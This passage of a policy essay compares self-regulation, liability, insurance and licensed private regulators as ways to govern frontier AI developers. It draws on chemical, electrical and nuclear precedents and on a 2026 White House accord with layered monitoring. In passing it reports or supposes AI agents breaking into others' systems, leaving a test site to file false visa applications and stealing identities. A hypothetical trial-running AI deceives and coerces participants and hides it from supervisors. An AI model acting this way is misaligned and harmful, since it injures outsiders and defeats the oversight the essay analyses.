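So far the rival always notices. Suppose instead that it notices a breach with probability q in each round, and that an unnoticed breach has no consequences. One breach gains the cheat T−R. If the rival notices, the cheat loses R−P in every later round, which is worth δ(R−P)/(1−δ) today. Care pays only if q times that loss is at least as large as the gain, so

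q ≥ (T−R)(1−δ)/(δ(R−P)).

| Weight on the future (δ) | Gain from one breach | Loss if noticed | Chance of notice needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.33 | No chance is high enough |

The first two rows are encouraging for self-regulation because patient companies don't need to catch every breach. At δ = 0.8, catching one in four is enough. But the share they need to catch rises quickly as they become less patient. A developer that expects its next model to determine who wins the market has a low δ, because it expects few more rounds like this one.

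The model assumes that payoffs stay the same, that there are no false alarms and that punishment lasts for ever. With more than two companies, someone also has to work out who cheated. Even when every condition holds, the formula shows only that care can last. Carelessness can last too, because if both companies begin by cutting corners, neither gains by being careful alone. In this version, a company also punishes its rival's carelessness by becoming careless itself, which would badly harm everyone else. Real industries would need a penalty that falls only on the offender, such as lost customers or expulsion.

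The assumption that matters most for AI is that R is greater than P, meaning that companies do better when all are careful than when all are careless. This is reasonable if accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry or provoke harsh laws. But R, T and P measure only the companies' own earnings. If the harm falls on strangers who can't trace it, two careless developers might each earn 4 instead of 1. They would then have no reason to keep each other careful, no matter how patient they were or how well they could watch each other.

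### Evidence from electrical goods, chemicals and nuclear power

Defenders of private certification often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that tests electrical goods. Fire insurers funded it in its early years because they had to pay for fire damage. They had sent an electrical engineer, William Henry Merrill, to examine the wiring at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair, and he persuaded them to support a permanent testing laboratory, which opened the next year. A manufacturer submitted a product, such as a lamp, and UL tested it against a published standard. If the lamp passed, the manufacturer could put UL's label on that design, and inspectors visited the factory to check that the lamps it was selling still matched the sample.

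No general law made manufacturers submit their products to UL, but insurers and shops preferred goods with its label, and getting one became normal. Cities later turned the insurers' electrical code into local law, and federal workplace rules now require a recognised laboratory to approve many kinds of equipment. UL's long history shows that private testers can set standards that a whole industry accepts. It can't show how many fires they prevented, because there is no way to observe the same period without them. Lamps are also easier to test than frontier models. A lamp that overheats in the laboratory will probably overheat in a kitchen, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently on a real website.

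The chemical industry has better data on self-regulation, but the results are less encouraging. After a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Nash, who has compared such programmes, finds that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts. Members of the American association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included 106 management practices on matters such as waste and emergency plans. They mostly assessed their own progress and faced no explicit penalty for falling short.

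In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the programme with other chemical companies before and after it began. They used the toxic releases that American factories have to report to the federal government, weighted the chemicals by how poisonous they were, and adjusted for each factory's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more for their size were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

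Lenox (2004) attributes such failures to three problems that economists had already found in insurance and public goods, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Adverse selection means that the wrong companies join, since heavy polluters gain the most from looking respectable. Moral hazard means that a company makes less effort once it has joined. Free riding means that companies benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing their share of the work. A careless AI developer could similarly sign a safety pledge mainly to look like its more careful rivals.

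Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was cleaning up over time, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Companies in the study's comparison chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and got an even less flattering result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent.

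But Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds. The programme therefore seems to have worked for accidents but failed for pollution, even though its enforcement was weak in both cases. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the pollution drifts off the site. If so, AI developers' voluntary rules should work better at preventing a model from damaging its developer's own systems than at preventing it from harming outsiders.

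Nuclear power is the strongest example for defenders of self-regulation. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its teams include experienced people from other plants who know where to look for trouble. They grade each plant, and the chief executives hear the grades in front of each other. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists peer pressure among the reasons INPO works and describes the difference between INPO and the official regulator as "excellence vs minimum" compliance.

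Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, based on detailed research inside the nuclear industry, judged INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' belief that a bad accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. According to industry figures, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. INPO wasn't the only cause, because the government regulator also changed its rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. Still, a fall this large is hard to reconcile with the view that industry bodies exist only for show.

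Rees also describes a case that shows how much INPO depended on the state. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the company that ran it did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's directors, and the top executives left. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator acted, but INPO had noticed the problem first and could explain what was wrong.

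Some critics thought the regulator was too weak to deserve much credit. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog POGO, quotes an NRC official who said in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant that same year, so it may have been lax about most things and still frightened companies by occasionally closing a plant.

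Insurance also strengthened INPO. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will cover, all the other reactor operators have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, says this made the plants "the effective insurers of each other", and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He stresses that no law created INPO, but the Price-Anderson Act gave every company a financial reason to care about the safety of other companies' reactors.

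### What the successful schemes had in common

| Scheme | Who checked | What a bad result cost |
|---|---|---|
| UL | Testers, with visits to the factory | No label, and so fewer sales |
| Responsible Care in its early years | Mostly the members themselves | Very little |
| INPO | Experienced staff from other plants | Shame among peers, trouble with insurers and a possible visit from the NRC |

King says in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective self-regulation programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. These programmes also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have forums where members can negotiate new rules.

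Responsible Care moved in this direction. When the researchers' criticism reached the press in 2002, an industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes, and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. A defender of self-regulation could fairly call this soft law at its best, since outsiders found a fault and the industry fixed it without a statute. But the fix took more than a decade and depended on pollution data that companies had to publish by law. The quality of such schemes also varies by country. According to *Voluntary Codes*, chemical associations in many countries don't make Responsible Care a condition of membership.

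Ellis warns that other industries differ from nuclear power. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they competed less. They also used nearly identical technology, had few secrets to protect, and had all lived through the same transforming accident. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and guard their training methods closely. INPO's inspectors spend two weeks at each other's plants, but an engineer who did the same at a rival's laboratory would almost certainly learn something valuable. A separate auditor who promised confidentiality might avoid this problem, but would need to be as skilled as the engineers.

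This record qualifies the case for self-regulation but does not defeat it. Private bodies did the detailed work well, arguably better than officials could have. They needed backing from someone with power over their members, but this could be an insurer, or a regulator that rarely had to act. Threatening to pass a law can be much less burdensome than passing one, but companies will discount the threat if they think the government does not intend to carry it out.

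### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the American developers tried a version of this. President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document at the White House, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which designs AI chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

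Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the Accord, which has four layers of control. In the first, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The Accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and states that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the second, an internal team checks that the first layer works and that somebody fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check. In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

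If these layers work, they could catch mistakes like the false visa applications. A monitoring system should have detected that the agent had left its practice website. If the system was switched off, the internal team should have found out, and if the team had grown careless, the auditor might have. Each layer backs up the one before it, but they all depend on the company giving accurate information to the people checking it.

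The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which Musk described as "generally grading each other's homework", according to Townhall. INPO's inspectors do roughly the same, but they visit the plants they evaluate.

National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certification. It doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, whether anyone outside the company will see the results, or what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

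The pact's wording is also loose. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments, who used to negotiate binding agreements with companies, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The official says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove a breach. This is a good point, although the pact also contains the firmer statement that the companies "are committed to doing this".

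Later promises were easier to check. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, though it is much harder for them to tell whether the auditor is any good.

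The Accord therefore has two of the three things that King found in effective programmes: outside checks and a forum for new rules. It lacks the third, discipline, and nobody has settled how impartial the checks will be. The signatories did acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the threat of legislation remains. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished job, so they seem to disagree about how real that threat is.

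### Cato's welcome and the problem of newcomers

The Cato Institute thinks the Accord may have more force than it appears to, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. If a developer publicly promised to employ an independent auditor and then didn't, the FTC could treat that as deception. The company would still choose its own promise, and the FTC would enforce it under an old law that applies to every business. This arrangement would appeal to a classical liberal because nobody has to write a technical rule for AI. However, companies can protect themselves by promising less, or by hedging their promises with words like "believe" and "should".

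Cato also favours letting developers choose auditors who hold no government licence. A licensing office could become slow or limit the number of auditors, while competing auditors can try different methods. The National Law Review sees the same freedom as a weakness, because an auditor chosen and paid by a company may not want to upset it. UL's history suggests that both could be right, depending on who relies on the result. Fire insurers wanted accurate tests because they would pay if a label was wrong, but if only developers see an audit, none of its readers will have that reason to want it accurate.

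Cato expects audits to help the courts too. If something goes wrong, a record of sound controls and honest audits would help a judge tell a reckless company from one that followed the best practice of its time and was unlucky.

Cato's support for the voluntary scheme is qualified. Nobody has said what officials may do to a company that breaks its commitments, and Cato fears that they will punish companies arbitrarily. Its main objection to the scheme itself is that it doesn't bind newcomers. If a new frontier developer declines to sign, nothing obliges it to have an auditor or a board committee. The newcomer may also be the developer most tempted to cut corners, because it has less of a reputation to lose and is trying to catch up. In terms of the repeated game, it doesn't yet have much future income at stake, and its rivals can't threaten to expel it from a group it never joined.

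Cato considers a reply to its own objection. Courts in negligence cases ask whether a company took reasonable care, and industry custom is often good evidence of what is reasonable. If the signatories all use outside auditors for a few years, a victim's lawyer could argue that a developer without one was negligent, whether or not it had signed anything. The voluntary standard would then become part of the law for everyone, much as Hayek thought judges turn custom into rules.

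Cato itself acknowledges the difficulties with this reply. The courts would have to settle the matter case by case, which could take years. The largest companies would also have written a standard that later binds smaller companies that had no say in it. The people whom a failure might hurt would have had no say either, though a court can reject a custom it finds too lax.

Insurance might reach newcomers sooner. Nuclear operators could not easily stay out of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they needed insurance and insurers cared about INPO's inspections. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover a developer that had no outside auditor. But AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, which requires nuclear operators to carry liability coverage, so a developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can go uninsured. It would then learn what standard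 applied to it only after its model had hurt someone and the victim had sued.

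## The case for courts, liability and insurance

Many classical liberals think courts should spell out an AI developer's legal duties only when a victim sues. People already have a duty not to injure each other, damage property, break contracts or commit fraud, and judges can apply these duties to cases involving AI agents, as they once did to cases involving steam engines.

### Old rules for new machines

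The legal scholar Richard Epstein argued in *Simple Rules for a Complex World* (1995) that a modern society needs only about six basic rules, none of them specific to a technology. Under the first three, people own themselves, can acquire things nobody owns, and can trade by contract. The fourth, tort law, protects people and their property by letting the victim of a wrong sue for damages. The last two allow exceptions for emergencies and for governments that pay for what they take.

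Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes the same case for AI. When early elevators hurt people, for example, courts asked whether the builder had used sound materials and taken proper care. Legislatures then added detailed rules, including a 1901 Minnesota law that required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson thinks such laws go out of date quickly and that interest groups can shape them. He notes that the elevator operators' union wanted to keep unlicensed people out.

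The elevator courts were applying the law of negligence. A victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the damage. The duty covers only harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. A defendant who followed industry custom can still be liable. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, which Dickinson cites, a tugboat company lost barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The company had to pay even though most other tugs had none either.

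Dickinson argues that courts can extend these ideas to machines without a new statute. A Georgia court once held a telephone company liable for carelessly printing a repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear", even though nobody had meant to insult the shop. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable if bad design makes its model defame people, or if it learns of a false statement and lets the model repeat it.

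Cases are harder when nobody can find the mistake. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and its engineers can't explain why. Courts could presume the manufacturer was careless and make it prove otherwise, as they do when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a pedestrian. Or they could apply strict liability, under which whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes strict liability for frontier AI, which American courts already apply to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers.

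Strict liability also covers decisions that negligence tends to miss. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, notes that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy car. He expects them to ask similarly narrow questions about AI. A developer that followed the usual safety practices would then escape liability under negligence, even if it should never have built the model.

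Dickinson allows for strict liability but doesn't insist on it. Where nobody is at fault, he thinks it is more efficient for people to insure themselves. This would pay the victims but give the developer no reason to take more care. Hospital patients would also be buying insurance against harm from a company they had never dealt with.

The elevator is a good precedent for harms that are limited and easy to trace. A falling elevator injures a few people in a known building, and other builders can learn from the court case. Dickinson wants legal responses to come "after the harm, not before the idea". That approach is much less attractive if the harm is an engineered disease.

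Ball also disputes how old the American rules are and how gradually they developed. Ball says mid-twentieth-century scholars deliberately turned tort law into a tool of economic policy. The American Law Institute, a private body, wrote strict liability for products into its 1964 summary of the law, and most states adopted it within a few years. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aeroplane makers and day-care providers were struggling to get insurance. Judges can therefore cause sudden upheaval too. Ball still accepts that case law usually adapts well to real harms and that tort law is suited to most uses of AI.

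### Whether developers should pay for their users' crimes

Ball's main objection is to holding developers liable when customers misuse their models. He accepts that a company should be liable if its model escapes from a test environment and starts defrauding strangers. He wrote this in 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a case that closely fits his description. But he doesn't want fraud victims to be able to sue the developer if a criminal bought access to the model and used it to defraud them. He would rather offer developers a safe harbour if they accept private oversight.

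Ball compares AI to other technologies that a whole economy depends on. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it for supplying electricity to a fraudster's computer. The comparison is limited because a frontier developer can often monitor requests and train its model to refuse some of them, while a power company can't tell what its customers' computers are doing. Ball also notes that many of the industries with this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison is a better argument for replacing lawsuits with rules than for having neither.

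He also worries about foreseeability. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and sells the water. If the seller were liable for every foreseeable misuse of intelligence, there would soon be no water for sale. But a court could ask a narrower question, such as whether the developer knew that its model could write a particular kind of malicious software and left out a known safeguard.

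Ball also objects that plaintiffs sue whoever has the most money. The Chinese start-up Monica sold an agent called Manus that ran partly on Anthropic's model, and Ball expects that anyone harmed by a business using Manus would sue Anthropic, however small its part. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, addresses this by making the developer liable only if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the harmful conduct or could have foreseen it. In Weil's example, a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities without being told to.

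Ball's last worry is that randomly chosen jurors with no training in AI would write the first real safety standards, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back by months. Weil replies that strict liability spares jurors the hardest question, which is what precautions were reasonable. Jurors would also hear from experts and know how the model had failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance would not. This reply addresses the worry about expertise well, but it is weaker on predictability. Jurors would still have to set damages under strict liability, and Ball points out that courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries.

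### When paying afterwards is not enough

Liability lets people take risks as long as they pay for the damage. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why anyone should ever forbid an act if the person who does it compensates the victims in full.

One of his answers is that people would dread having their arms broken even if they were certain that the attacker would pay. If assault were legal at a price, people who were never attacked would still be afraid, and no particular attacker would owe them anything for it. Another answer is that exact compensation leaves the victim no better off than before, so whoever pays it keeps all the benefit of a deal that the victim never had a chance to negotiate.

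Nozick doesn't conclude that people should need consent for everything. Drivers can't negotiate with every pedestrian they might hit, and almost any activity carries some risk. He couldn't find a principled way for a theory of natural rights to say what probability of harm is too high. He did set out three ways to treat a risky act:

- Forbid it, and punish people who do it even if nobody gets hurt.
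- Permit it if the person compensates those who actually get hurt.
- Permit it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk.

Tort law mostly allows risky activities and requires compensation for the harm they cause. That works for a corrupted file, which the developer can pay to restore, but it works badly for a disease engineered with a model's help. People would fear the disease however much compensation they were promised, and those it killed could not be compensated. A libertarian who follows Nozick can therefore support forbidding some risks outright.

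But Nozick thought that people who prohibit a risky activity could owe compensation to those they stop. If others forbid an epileptic to drive, he argued, they must compensate that person for the disadvantage, for example by helping to pay for taxis, because driving is a normal and important part of life and the person might never have hit anyone. He thought no compensation was due to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on other people. He applied the same principle to private justice. As the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, he thought people who enforced their own rights could put everyone nearby at risk, so the main protective agency could stop them but would have to compensate them.

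It is hard to say which of these cases frontier AI resembles. If the state stopped one developer while its rivals continued similar work, that developer would resemble the epileptic, and the public might owe it some compensation for the disadvantage, though not for all its lost profits. A developer that knowingly released a model able to design a plague would be closer to the roulette player.

### Four reasons to prefer liability or regulation

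In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares liability and regulation on four grounds, asking which reduces accidents at the lowest cost.

The people who run a risky activity usually know more about it than officials do, which is a reason to prefer liability to rules. A factory owner who knows the machines and will have to pay for accidents will choose better precautions than a distant official could. Frontier developers also know their models better than officials do, but they often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, so their advantage is smaller than the factory owner's.

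The case for regulation over liability is stronger when a company can't pay the damages a court could award. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and it has too little reason to prevent the harm. A company also has too little reason if it might never be sued. A victim may not know who caused the harm, or thousands of people may each lose too little to make suing worthwhile. For example, the Philadelphia police learned that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip only because the company found out and told them.

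Shavell's fourth ground, administrative costs, tends to favour liability, because courts are needed only after something goes wrong, while inspectors must be paid every year. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with about 85 per cent under America's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

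Shavell thought society could use both liability and regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he assumes that the regulator can't tell how dangerous each company is. A single standard will then be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. If companies are also liable for harm, the regulator can set a lower standard, and the more dangerous companies will have a reason to go beyond it.

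### A harm larger than the company

In his May 2026 newsletter essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, Ball illustrates the judgment-proof problem with a hypothetical cyberattack that uses an Anthropic model and does $5 trillion of damage. He values Anthropic at $800 billion, so even if the company handed over everything, the victims would recover at most 16 cents for each dollar they lost.

The shortfall also changes what the company does beforehand. Imagine a precaution that costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The expected saving to society is

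0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion a year,

so the precaution is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its whole value. Its own expected saving is

0.1% × $800 billion = $0.8 billion a year.

It would be spending $2 billion to save $0.8 billion, so it declines, and society is worse off by $3 billion a year.

This calculation assumes strict liability. A negligence rule would give the company a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution. If a court accepted the precaution as reasonable care, a company that took it would owe nothing even if the attack still happened. It would avoid the whole 0.2 per cent chance of losing $800 billion, which is worth $1.6 billion a year but is still not enough to justify the precaution.

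Strict liability would give the company enough reason to act only if it were worth at least $2 trillion. Anthropic's prospectus described a path to a higher value than that, but a newcomer worth $20 billion would save only $20 million a year, a hundredth of what the precaution costs. Weil writes in Noema that once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the damage gets.

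Managers may still act because they fear prison or do not want to help anyone wreck a country's banks. The calculation shows only that the threat of damages is not enough by itself. This is one reason Ball, who opposes most AI regulation, supports some rules against catastrophic misuse.

### Putting a price on near misses

Weil agrees that nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he therefore proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court should add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe.

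He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes 100 of them ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury decides that using such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives another $20 million.

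*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives Weil's general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the harm to this victim, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind that the company can pay for. The last fraction measures how closely this victim's kind of injury is connected to the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average across all the smaller harms. The fraction stops a company from greatly reducing its bill by fixing only failures that have little to do with the catastrophe.

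Weil's simple example works only if the clinical trial was certain to go wrong. If it had a one in ten chance of going wrong, the developer would expect to pay just $0.2 billion for creating a $2 billion risk. The formula can correct for this because CT is the *expected* harm, which falls to $1 million, so the total punitive damages rise to $20 billion. But if the chance were one in a thousand, the damages would have to be $2 trillion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

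So the scheme needs fairly common near misses, and Weil accepts that it works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. Developers might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures while the large danger remains, as a reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes. It says courts should respond by giving the elasticity terms, EP and EA, a lot of weight. That is sensible in theory, but these are probably the hardest numbers for a jury to estimate. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe when they decide how strict to be, and that they know less because nothing has yet gone wrong.

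American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards ten or more times larger than the actual harm would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times larger. He believes state courts can change the rules on fault, but would prefer legislatures to act, so that developers know what they face before the first big case. He and Dickinson both want courts at the centre, but they disagree on an important point, because Weil wants a new statute to tell the courts what to do.

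Even then, liability would not cover some harms. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes its model's weights. This helps Chinese developers catch up, which leads OpenAI to rush and release something dangerous. No court would make the first company pay for the resulting harm.

### Whether insurance can fill the gap

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor show that it had enough money of its own would not be allowed to deploy the model. The insurer would want to know about the developer's precautions before setting a price, so a careless developer would pay more from the start.

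Requiring developers to carry insurance could work well for losses that an insurer can afford. A start-up worth $1 billion has little financial reason to worry about a $10 billion accident, but its insurer would. But the requirement would have to begin before deployment, because some of the agents that broke into other people's computers in 2026 were still being tested.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several other kinds of policy. Specialists have begun to offer cover instead. In 2025 Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for businesses whose AI tools perform badly, for example when a chatbot invents answers. A start-up called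 AIUC combined insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits, much as America's fire insurers once paid for testing electrical goods.

These policies mostly suit ordinary business losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. The full $300 million would cover only 0.006 per cent of the damage in Ball's example. Insurers can survive one large claim, but they worry that a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day.

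Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site now carries about $500 million of its own insurance. If damages exceed that, all the operators contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do. Insurers paid about $71 million for Three Mile Island, and no accident has yet required the shared contributions. But the Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at close to $200 billion, so the fund could be far too small for a severe accident.

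Weil thinks this would be a poor model for AI. The cap makes sense if the aim is to guarantee victims some money, but it removes the operator's financial reason to prevent damage above that amount. He finds that tolerable for nuclear power because officials know how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system. There are also only a handful of frontier developers to share a loss, while Price-Anderson spreads it across more than 90 reactors. Five companies worth $800 billion each would be worth $4 trillion together, less than the damage in Ball's example.

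The $2 billion precaution shows how much insurance would be needed without such a cap. Suppose the insurer can see whether the developer has taken the precaution and lowers the premium to match, and the developer remains liable for anything above the cover. The more cover the law requires, the more the precaution saves the developer.

| Compulsory cover | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $2 billion a year? |
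|---|---|---|
| None | $0.80 billion | No |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported cover | $0.80 billion | No |
| $16 billion, about the size of the Price-Anderson fund | $0.82 billion | No |
| $700 billion, about the capital of all the world's reinsurers | $1.50 billion | No |
| $1.2 trillion | $2.00 billion | Just |

No insurer could promise to pay more than the combined funds of all reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. Compulsory insurance can therefore make developers take account of large accidents, but not of the largest catastrophes.

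A duty to insure is also an enforced general rule. The law has to specify which developers need cover, how much they need, and what happens to those without it. The duty can pass Hayek's tests if it applies to every developer alike and the amount of cover depends on published measures of what a model can do. Dickinson might still object because a developer would need permission in advance, even though that permission would come from an insurer rather than an official. No insurer can sensibly price cover for an untested model, so developers would have to test their models and show the insurer the results.

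## The case for licensed private regulators

An insurer that reads a developer's test results before setting a premium already does part of a regulator's job. Some writers propose giving most of that job to private regulators, which would write standards and inspect developers. The state would license several competing regulators and check their work.

### From regulatory markets to opt-in certification

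Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Governments would decide what regulation should achieve and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. Every company would have to hire one, but could choose which one and switch later. For example, a government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. One regulator might search the cars' data for signs of risky driving, while a competitor looked for a cheaper way to meet the same target.

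Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures lack the technical skill to turn a word like "safe" into a test, and that industry bodies have more of that skill but aren't accountable to voters. The lack of accountability mattered little in 1836, when a private institute developed safety standards for steamboat boilers, because everybody agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. But people disagree about how much risk to accept from AI, and Hadfield and Clark think elected governments should settle such questions.

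Their example for frontier models is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would grant licences only to companies whose tests gave high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make biological toxins. The experts could add numerical requirements as they learned more. In theory, the companies would compete on cost, and developers couldn't shop around for a weaker test, because every licensed company would have to achieve the same outcome.

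Private regulators are harder for a government to oversee in frontier AI than in cars. A government can count car accidents and see which regulator's clients have too many. It can't wait for an engineered plague before judging an AI regulator, so experts would have to judge the quality of the tests, which is the technical work that governments find difficult.

Ball draws heavily on this proposal but makes it voluntary. He also borrows Hayek's distinction between a "nomocratic" structure, which rests on rules of process, and a "teleocratic" one, which serves a particular goal. He compares his framework to a constitution, which sets out how people resolve their disputes but not what they should decide. He would have private bodies try different safety standards because nobody yet knows which ones work.

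Ball also asks why people who dislike monopolies in other industries assume that the government should be the only supplier of regulation. He worries that a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens. Lawyers, for instance, might ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review a model's legal advice, and they would have only one agency to persuade.

Hayek might not have been entirely satisfied with Ball's proposal. He wanted anyone who met a published standard to have a right to certification, but Ball would let the government decide how many private regulators to license, so officials could turn away a qualified applicant.

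### How Ball's design would work

In Ball's design, a legislature would create a commission to license private regulators. Its members would include government officials with expertise in AI and people from outside government. Applicants would have to show that they were competent and independent of the industry. The commission could investigate the regulators but would have no broad power to write rules.

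A developer would then choose whether to apply to one of these regulators. The regulator would certify the developer if it met the published standards for safety and security, and would audit it every year. In return, the developer would get the safe harbour for misuse by its customers. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The hospital might then have to pay to rebuild its network itself, because few criminals could afford to cover the damage.

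A developer would lose the safe harbour if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdrew its certificate for breaking the standards. The safe harbour also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. A private regulator could still make good containment a condition of certification, so that a developer would have to contain its models properly to be protected from lawsuits over its customers' behaviour.

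Finally, the commission could revoke a regulator's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. Every developer with a certificate from that regulator would then lose its safe harbour.

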